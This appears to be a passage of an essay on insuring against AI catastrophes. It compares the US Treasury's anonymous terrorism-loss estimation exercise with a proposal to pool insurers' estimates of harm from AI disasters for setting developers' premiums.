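The American government already collects estimates of losses from unprecedented disasters without naming the insurers who made them. Its terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created in 2002, pays most of the insured losses from an attack above a certain size. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate their total losses, their own share and the government's share. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

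All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. A contractor combines their answers and gives the Treasury only anonymous totals. More than 700 companies seem to have taken part in 2017, so nobody could work out a single company's answer by subtraction. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They accept that such disasters might be larger and harder to predict than terrorist attacks, but argue that much of the damage, from a cyberattack or an engineered disease, would be a kind insurers already know how to estimate. That seems right for the size of a loss but is less convincing for its probability, which insurers do not have to estimate in the terrorism exercise.

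The exercise could therefore supply only half of what a risk-based premium needs, an estimate of the harm from each disaster. In Trout's plan a government agency makes that estimate, but hundreds of insurers with money at stake would probably do it better. Their combined figures could be public from the start because they would not single out any developer. Someone would still have to decide that B is three times as likely as A to cause the disaster, and pooling could not keep that judgment anonymous, because readers could guess which developer was which among five and would know if there were only two.
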